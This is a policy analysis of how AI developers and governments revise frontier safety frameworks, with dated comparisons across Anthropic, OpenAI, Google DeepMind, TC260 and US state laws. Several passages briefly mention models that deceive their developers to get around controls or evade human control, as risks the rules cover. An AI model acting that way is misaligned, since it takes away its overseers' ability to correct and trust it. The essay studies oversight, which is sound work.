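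OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal requirements, later listed harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, among the risks the company assesses. This suggests that outside rules can lead a developer to assess a risk even after removing it from its own list.

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it, even by temporary means, it would delete the model's weights and pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Version 3.0 withdrew the general commitment in February 2026.

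Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. This made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. Politics had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. A RAND report had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made the future safeguards easier to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

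Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They were at first rather negative about the new version but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause. They think admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise the company will not follow. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding comparable transparency.

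This case fits the critics' argument better than the other two, even though version 3.0 did not free any particular model for release. Anthropic withdrew the commitment when it could see that the next safeguards would be very expensive. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the nearer of its two thresholds for automated research, which version 3.0 then removed.

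OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models until it had specified the safeguards came under similar pressure later in the year. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at the time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

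OpenAI also tightened some of its practices in the meantime. Constantin estimates that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra when it confirmed the Critical rating two weeks later.

### Do revisions cluster before releases?

Companies launch models so often that some policy revisions will fall a few days before a launch by chance, even though the timing looks suspicious. If a company releases a model every *R* days, a random date has a *w*/*R* chance of falling in the *w* days before a release, as long as *w* is no larger than *R*. With a release every 60 days, the chance of falling in the two weeks before one is 14/60, or about 23%.

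Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks a total of six times before the end of 2025. The table compares each revision with the company's next main model release. "Tighter" means the company added a risk or a duty, and "looser" means it removed or weakened one.

| Revision | Next main release | Gap | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 days | Mixed: new threshold for AI research, less frequent testing |
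| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 1 day | Mostly tighter: covers models that might deceive their developers |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 52 days | Mostly tighter: new weapons threshold |
| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | o3 | 1 day | Mixed: safeguards reports added, persuasion dropped, competitor clause added |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 days | Looser: more insiders excluded |
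| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 57 days | Mostly tighter: harmful manipulation added, definitions sharpened |

Four of the six revisions came within two weeks of a model release. If each revision independently had a 23% chance of falling in that window, four or more would do so only about 3% of the time. But this result depends heavily on how often a company releases models and which releases are counted.

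Anthropic released six main models or upgrades between its first policy in September 2023 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about one every 102 days. A random date had a 14% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Two of Anthropic's three policy revisions in that period fell in those two-week windows, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but three revisions is a very small sample.

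OpenAI was releasing systems much faster. Between 1 January and 16 April 2025 it launched Operator, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5 and o3, an average of one every 21 days. The formula gives a 67% chance that a random date fell in the two weeks before a launch. The true share is about half, because three of the launches came within eleven days of each other and their two-week windows overlap. A revision in the two weeks before an OpenAI launch is therefore unsurprising. A one-day gap is more striking, since only about 5% of the dates in that period came the day before a launch, but choosing the window after seeing the dates can easily exaggerate a coincidence.

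Companies probably tend to revise their frameworks shortly before releases. That is only half of what critics predict, and it has an innocent explanation, since a company that expects a new model to bring new risks ought to update its rules before the launch. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework a day before a Gemini release, but the main addition was an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

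The direction of the changes modestly supports the critics. Three of the four revisions made close to a release loosened something important, while the two made further from one mostly tightened the rules. But only Anthropic's change on insiders loosened the rules without also tightening them, and version 2.1, though mostly tighter, dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance.

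The revisions of 2026 are just as varied. Anthropic's version 3.0 loosened its future commitments but added Risk Reports. Version 3.1 was mainly a clarification, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of those reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose its redactions but limited the fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see them. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 mostly tightened its rules. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company now responds to some risks before they become severe and requires more security against misuse.

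The best evidence would be an internal assessment showing whether a model failed the old rule and passed the new one. Without it, the insider case remains the most suspicious of the dated examples, but it does not prove that Anthropic changed the standard to protect a launch. Comparing policy changes with release dates also misses slower changes. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment would look harmless by that test, although it affected far more than a single launch.

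### The developers' reply

The developers' best answer is that a commitment by one company may not make anyone safer. Even a company that isn't greedy can face a collective action problem, because it might prefer that all developers slow down, yet lose its position if it slows down alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

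The problem is real, but it does not justify every change. Anthropic says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals. Outsiders also cannot easily check the argument, because a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would make the same decision. Williams and Freund add that a company that believes in this problem should press harder for regulation, since a law could bind its competitors too. Anthropic has since partly done this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

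Developers also say they learn from using their rules. Anthropic's own rules originally required it to run full evaluations every three months. In its review of the first year, it disclosed that it had once finished three days late and had fallen short in other small ways. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

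Anthropic's explanation about quality is believable, because the company overran its deadline by only three days and hardly needed to double the interval to avoid doing so again. A critic could still say that it missed a deadline and gave itself a longer one. Anthropic also found that some laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. No committee could have foreseen all of this in 2023, and a rule that nobody could revise would have kept the mistakes in place.

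The most persuasive reply would be a record of decisions that hurt the company commercially. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account, but in November 2026 he added a case that outsiders could examine. For its next model, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

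Anthropic's six-week delay was long for an industry in which competitors release new models every month or two, so it counts against the idea that companies always put commercial timing first. Its effect on safety may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason may be that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

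*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international coordination. As another part of its plan, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this offer inadequate.

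The delay could have been sincere despite the small estimate. As the collective action argument predicts, a company can make a real sacrifice and still change little because its competitors keep going. But Amodei announced the delay as a voluntary step, and the company's present leaders could decide differently next time. The delay is therefore evidence about those leaders, but little evidence about whether the company's written rules would hold under pressure.

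### Governments also change rules for commercial reasons

Commercial timing can also influence state rules, as it did in American aviation. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It barred the regulator from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two new versions of the 737 MAX lacked one and were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Boeing asked for relief and warned that it might cancel one of them. In late December 2022, Congress exempted both through the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

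Congress thus relaxed a safety rule just as the rule was about to delay a product, which is what critics accuse AI companies of doing. The EU's postponement of its requirements for high-risk AI is a less clear example, because unfinished standards gave legislators another reason to wait. Anthropic also describes a broader policy shift towards competitiveness, though it is not a neutral observer because it faces regulation itself.

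When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it needed no approval beyond its own board's. Boeing, by contrast, had to win over a legislature that did not profit from selling the aircraft, and it had to accept new safety requirements in return.

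## The case for laws that fix the duty and leave the detail to faster documents

Legislators can try to avoid both slow committees and self-serving revisions by splitting the rules between two documents. A statute sets duties that should last for years, such as publishing a safety framework, following it, reporting serious incidents and submitting to audits. The thresholds, tests and safeguards go into a second document that its author can rewrite in weeks. On this view, the state can revise its own rules more slowly than developers build models, as long as it makes sure that somebody keeps the second document current and that developers obey it.

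Much then depends on who writes the second document. A consensus committee writes it for the EU's high-risk systems, and the standards came late. California, New York and Illinois leave it to each developer, which removes the wait but brings back the conflict of interest.

### The theory behind the division

Planned adaptive regulation is the oldest version of the idea. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described it in 2010 as a programme that commits in advance to revising a rule as knowledge improves and takes steps to produce that knowledge. American air-quality standards are an example, because the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years. The approach responds to Collingridge's dilemma by letting officials act early and plan to correct mistakes later. But a schedule does not guarantee correction, and the agency has often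 missed its deadline.

Jonas Schuett and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe a particular protocol for testing them. Rules are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles and probably moving towards rules as regulators learn, provided that regulators closely oversee how developers apply the principles and governments urgently build the capacity for that oversight.

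Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets in 2023. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators could compete to develop better methods and could change them without new legislation. But they would have a reason to please the companies that pay them, so the government would have to check their results and withdraw licences from lax ones.

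Developers have used the same theory to argue against detailed early laws. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that legislation written in 2023 and 2024 would probably have been ineffective because it was unclear then what form AI's risks would take or how best to test for them. The argument has merit, but it gives companies a reason to oppose detailed binding rules for as long as the science is unsettled.

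California's law is the clearest attempt to put the theory into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. It presents the law as a way out because the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows public bodies to verify their claims. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The law meets only part of what Schuett and colleagues asked for, because it gives no state body the power to test a model.

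### The rules for changing a framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies most of its duties to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and criteria for updating the framework. The law does not prescribe the thresholds or the safeguards.

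SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no change. If the developer makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law does not define "material", so the developer decides first whether a change counts.

New York adopted nearly the same text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original version of the RAISE Act before it took effect, and includes California's yearly review and 30-day deadline. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The New York act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can make regulations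 and may require developers to send it their frameworks.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that all three states use the same core template. Illinois has the same rules as California on changing a framework but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

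The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which took less than ten months to draft, is stricter about what a framework must achieve. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories for a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the systemic risks of their models acceptable. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined it. A new model that is too capable for the existing safeguards could therefore trigger an earlier review. Signatories record what they changed in each update and why, and give the Commission's AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.

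| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, for signatories |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if needed |
| Notice of a change | Public, within 30 days | Public, within 30 days | Public, within 30 days | AI Office, within five business days |
| Reasons for a change | Required if material | Required if material | Required if material | Required |
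| Who checks compliance | Attorney General | Attorney General and new office | Attorney General, emergency agency and auditor | AI Office |
| Outside approval of a change | None | None | None | None |

Nobody outside the company can veto a change under any of the four. Employees come closest to a right to object in California, where SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General. The final RAISE Act dropped similar protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

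The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company in scope. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act permits fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act but not of the voluntary code. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

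The American laws are better at bringing new information to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. TC260 dropped its sentence on deceptive AI, perhaps for lack of a test. The American legislatures covered the same risk without a test by requiring developers to report what they see, though this only works if developers notice the deception.

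### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI responded by publishing a second framework, the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. The company designates this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its legal framework in California. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code.

The new document follows the legal rules on revision closely. Several senior staff, including the general counsel and the heads of the safety teams, can propose changes. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, and to reassess the document at least every 12 months. By contrast, the chief executive or a designee decides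 on changes to the Preparedness Framework.

The third and highest risk tier for biological weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But the legal document omits OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. It also has no competitor clause, so it is not simply a weaker copy of the Preparedness Framework.

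Keeping two frameworks limits what a regulator can enforce. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken its separate legal framework. California's Attorney General might reply that the Preparedness Framework also meets the law's definition of a framework, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages such risk would apply to both documents.

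Anthropic similarly separates its main policy from its legal compliance documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a numerical limit. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic addresses such legal definitions in the compliance documents, so it can revise its main policy without necessarily changing the text that legally binds it.

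Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter than the American laws in one respect. It requires the company to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, while the laws let a developer work under a new version for up to a month before publishing it.

### A safeguard weakened a week before release

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside experts will spend four weeks attacking a model's biological-weapons filters before any release. On 1 March 2028 the developer cuts this to one week, and on 8 March it releases a new model. All three American legal frameworks will be in force by then, unless they are amended first.

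In California, the developer could be fined for skipping three weeks of testing, because that would break its own framework. But it can change the framework first, and then has until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons. By then the public will have had the model for 23 days.

The developer does have to publish a transparency report by the release date, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. A careful reader of the report might notice the shorter test. If the old framework is still on the developer's website and the developer claims to be following it, the Attorney General could sue over a misleading statement. A court might even hold the developer to the old text until it publishes the new one, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish and comply with the same framework, though the wording does not settle this. But if the developer publishes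 the weaker text on 1 March with a frank explanation, the Attorney General has very little basis for a suit.

The result in New York would be much the same. Its new office might by then require developers to submit their frameworks, so it could learn of the change sooner. But the RAISE Act gives the office no power to reject a framework, and the 30-day deadline is the same.

In Illinois an auditor would eventually examine the episode, but if the developer's audit for 2028 finished in February, the next one might not begin until early 2029. The auditor would check that the developer published its change on time, gave a reason and followed whichever version of its framework was in force. A one-week test would pass if the developer ran it exactly as the new framework described. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and can see unredacted documents, so the report could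 record that managers shortened the test a week before the launch. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

Officials see the change earliest under the EU code. If the developer has signed the code, the AI Office must receive the new version and the reasons for it by 8 March, the day of the release. The office can also challenge the substance of the change, because the developer must be able to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and that its framework is state of the art. If one week of testing is plainly worse than what other developers do, it would be hard to show that the framework is state of the art. But the developer doesn't need permission to release the model, and it chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

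Anthropic's narrower security standard and OpenAI's removal of persuasion, the two suspicious revisions of 2025, would both have met the American laws' 30-day rule with weeks to spare, because each company published its change and its reasons before the launch. The laws target developers that change their rules in secret or ignore them, and critics didn't accuse either company of that.

### The company still writes the rule

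Critics can object that such laws incorporate a framework that the company wrote and can revise. A developer that faces a fine for breaking a promise also has a reason to promise less. The duty to "comply with" a framework is only as demanding as the framework, and a vague one is easier to follow, while violations of it are harder to prosecute.

Under the statutes, a developer cannot drop any of the ten subjects or redefine catastrophic risk, which the laws tie to weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. It must also publicly explain each material change it makes. Legislators, investors and courts can use those explanations later, even if nobody can act on them immediately.

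A law can require a company to address a risk without ensuring that the company says much about it. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for this risk although it does for the others, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The company may be right, but the outside rules have not produced a test for this risk.

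Supporters of SB 53 could fairly answer that the law's stated intent is "to create more transparency", not to set a safety standard. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and expect California to need better ways to evaluate models and obtain reports of serious incidents. The objection is therefore a weaker criticism of SB 53 than of anyone who treats the law as sufficient.

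#### Audits

An audit would at least stop the company from being the only judge of whether it followed its own text. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to independent verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

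A 2025 draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have required annual audits. They were to start in 2030, which was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them, and New York also dropped audits from its bill. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Illinois was the first state to impose them.

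The Illinois audit only partly answers the objection, because it checks compliance with the framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic's voluntary version has the same limit, since the company plans to commission an outside review of its policy about once a year that covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". An auditor would need a standard to judge whether one week of testing was enough, or four, and writing that standard would bring back the problem of slow committees.

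#### Powers to update the law

The statutes can also become outdated. A threshold of 10^26 operations may miss dangerous models as developers learn to build equally capable ones with less computing. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day need additional legislation.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. New York's office will recommend amendments from 2028 and the Illinois emergency agency from 2029. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, which is more useful because it needs no new legislative vote.

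Legislatures can be slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and an amendment they agreed on became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The duties begin in January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed the act. The EU can change the AI Act's computing threshold more quickly, because the Commission can amend it alone unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

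The EU code has a similar gap. A statement published with the code, and reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, urged the Commission to present a mechanism for updating the safety chapter at the same time. In the meantime, the code's commitments are to be interpreted by their purpose because AI develops so quickly, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes. This helps a regulator deal with risks the drafters did not foresee, but it leaves companies less certain about what they have agreed to.

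Most of these powers concern which companies the law covers, what they must report or how to interpret the text. Even if the Department of Technology updated every definition, a developer could still shorten its testing.

#### Amodei's legislative principles

The most direct reply to the objection is to give someone else the final decision. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposed five principles for federal legislation that would do this, at least for the most serious risks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

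1. Companies would assess the risks every time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties licensed by them, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
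5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle matters most here because it would let the government block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. In the example above, the developer could still cut its own testing to one week, but the model would also have to pass a test that the developer did not write. The licensed testers resemble the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Amodei would also require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

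The company Amodei runs would have to obey these rules, which counts in the proposal's favour, though a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a small one. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. This argument is a stronger case for binding every developer than anything in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

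Mandatory tests would again depend on whether the state can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different proposal, in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. Under that plan CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every launch. Amodei's version would let the government block a release, but it would still need enough staff. If the government could not finish its tests, it would have to either delay safe models or let dangerous ones through.

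Congress is not close to passing such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects them to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety.

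## How often the documents have been revised

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to review their frameworks every year, but a review can leave the text unchanged. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023 and OpenAI only two, while TC260 has replaced its framework every September.

### Every version up to December 2026

The table covers the TC260 Framework and the three company frameworks up to 5 December 2026. None of the 18 texts is a law. "Guidance" means advice from TC260 that organisations do not have to follow, and "own promise" means rules that a company has set for itself and can change.

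| Document | Version | Date | Days since last version | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 Framework | 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | – | No, guidance |
| | 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | 371 | No, guidance |
| | 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | 364 | No, guidance |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | Own promise |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Own promise |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Own promise |
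| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Own promise |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Own promise |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Own promise |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Own promise |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Own promise |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Own promise |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Beta | 18 December 2023 | – | Own promise |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | Own promise |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | Own promise |
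| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Own promise |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Own promise |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Own promise |

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still lists version 3.4 as current. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have replaced their latest versions either. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it applied its April 2025 version, which was then 504 days old. By 5 December that version had been in place for 599 days, longer than any other in the table.

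A new version can be easy to miss. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.1 by adding a section to the blog post that had introduced version 3.0 almost seven months earlier.

The last column doesn't show some differences in force. Google DeepMind's promises are softer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in places. Version 2.0 of its framework, as AGORA reproduces it, says what the company "intends" to test and which security levels it "recommends". TC260's guidance may carry more weight than the word "guidance" suggests. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use TC260's framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Chinese developers may therefore have good reason to follow it, even though no law requires them to.

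### The ranking depends on what is counted

The fairest date to start counting from is 9 September 2024, the first day all four documents existed. Since then Anthropic has issued eight new versions, Google DeepMind three, TC260 two and OpenAI one.

Most of Anthropic's lead disappears if only whole-number versions count. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and TC260 have each issued two since that date, and OpenAI has issued one. Anthropic's two rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, came after 392 and 497 days, both longer than TC260 took for either of its yearly editions.

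Anthropic's average interval of 128 days is also misleading, because no actual interval was close to that. Five of the eight were 44 days or shorter, and the other three were 167 days or longer. Most of the short intervals were between the four revisions from April to July 2026, which came 27 to 43 days apart.

Much of that burst of revisions corrected version 3.0. Anthropic explained that readers had pointed out two unclear passages, which version 3.1 clarified. One was the threshold for automated AI research, which the company reworded again in July, so the threshold had three wordings in 134 days. A committee that publishes once a year would have left the first wording in place until the next edition. The quick corrections are an advantage, but they are better evidence of how fast Anthropic can fix its own drafting than of how fast it responds to new capabilities.

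Version numbers are an imperfect guide to importance, though, because whoever writes a document also chooses its number. Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision" to a footnote, yet that footnote determined whether the company had to protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said on its website that neither edit in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but the change log in its current text lists "some substantive changes" in the research threshold. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 also did more than clarify the policy, since one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers and the other revised a weapons threshold.

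A measure that avoids judging the size of each revision is the average age of the text. Someone who looked up a framework on a random day would find a text of a certain age, and a long gap between versions would affect more of those days than a short one. If the versions lasted *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ days and so on, the average age is

(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃² + …) / 2(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + …)

From each document's first version to 5 December 2026, counting the current version's life so far, the results are:

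- Google DeepMind: 117 days
- Anthropic: 125 days
- TC260: 169 days
- OpenAI: 274 days

Google DeepMind's text was slightly newer on average than Anthropic's, even though it published fewer than half as many versions, because it spaced them more evenly. Anthropic published nine versions to TC260's three, but its text was only about six weeks newer on average. If only Anthropic's rewrites count, the average age of its text rises to 205 days, which is older than TC260's.

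OpenAI comes last on all of these measures. It published its first framework almost nine months before TC260 did, but has revised it only once since then, while TC260 has revised its own twice. Axios reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates back to 2023. The claim that companies revise faster than state committees therefore holds for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the qualifications above, but not for OpenAI.

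OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its risk levels speculative and said that the section containing them was "intended to be updated frequently", but OpenAI then did not revise the text for 484 days.

#### Changes that no version count includes

OpenAI still applied the framework during that gap, publishing findings under it for six systems, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, before issuing version 2.

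OpenAI has also changed its practices without changing the framework. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capability, and it began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. Eleven days later, it described a wider set of new rules. For example, if its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By then OpenAI had also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

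These changes took weeks at most, so the age of the Preparedness Framework is a poor measure of how quickly OpenAI can act. But a practice outside a company's framework is easier to drop quietly. OpenAI said it would bring the new safeguards together in a revised framework. Until it does, outsiders can hold it only to what it wrote in a blog post.

Anthropic has also made changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is separate from the policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal it had completed early, which was to build an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The policy stayed at version 3.4.

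TC260 likewise issues practice guides and standards between editions of its framework. A fuller count would include all of these texts, but they differ so much in length and purpose that the total would mean little.

### What sets each calendar

TC260's release dates are tied to National Cybersecurity Week, a public awareness campaign that China holds every September. The committee has published each edition during that week. According to 新华网, it released version 3.0 at the opening ceremony of the 2026 event. All three releases fell on a Monday, 53 and then 52 weeks apart.

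The official notice gives a different reason for the new edition, citing new trends in AI and new challenges for safety governance. Both explanations can be true, since changes in the technology give TC260 new material to cover, while the date of the event probably decides when it publishes. The three editions form a pattern, but no published rule requires the committee to produce a fourth in September 2027.

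Chinese commentators present the yearly revisions as a strength. Wen told CCTV News that three versions in three years reflected a style of governance known as 小步快跑, roughly "small steps at a quick pace". This means publishing a usable text early and improving it often instead of waiting for a complete one. The approach resembles Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that are easy to correct.

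The yearly releases are quick for formal standard-setting, since the national standard on generative AI took effect 20 months after the technical document it grew out of. But their changes have not been especially small. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes an edition that kept the overall structure but added a class of risks and a five-level grading system, and rewrote the safety guidelines. Anthropic's revisions of spring 2026 are a better example of small, quick steps.

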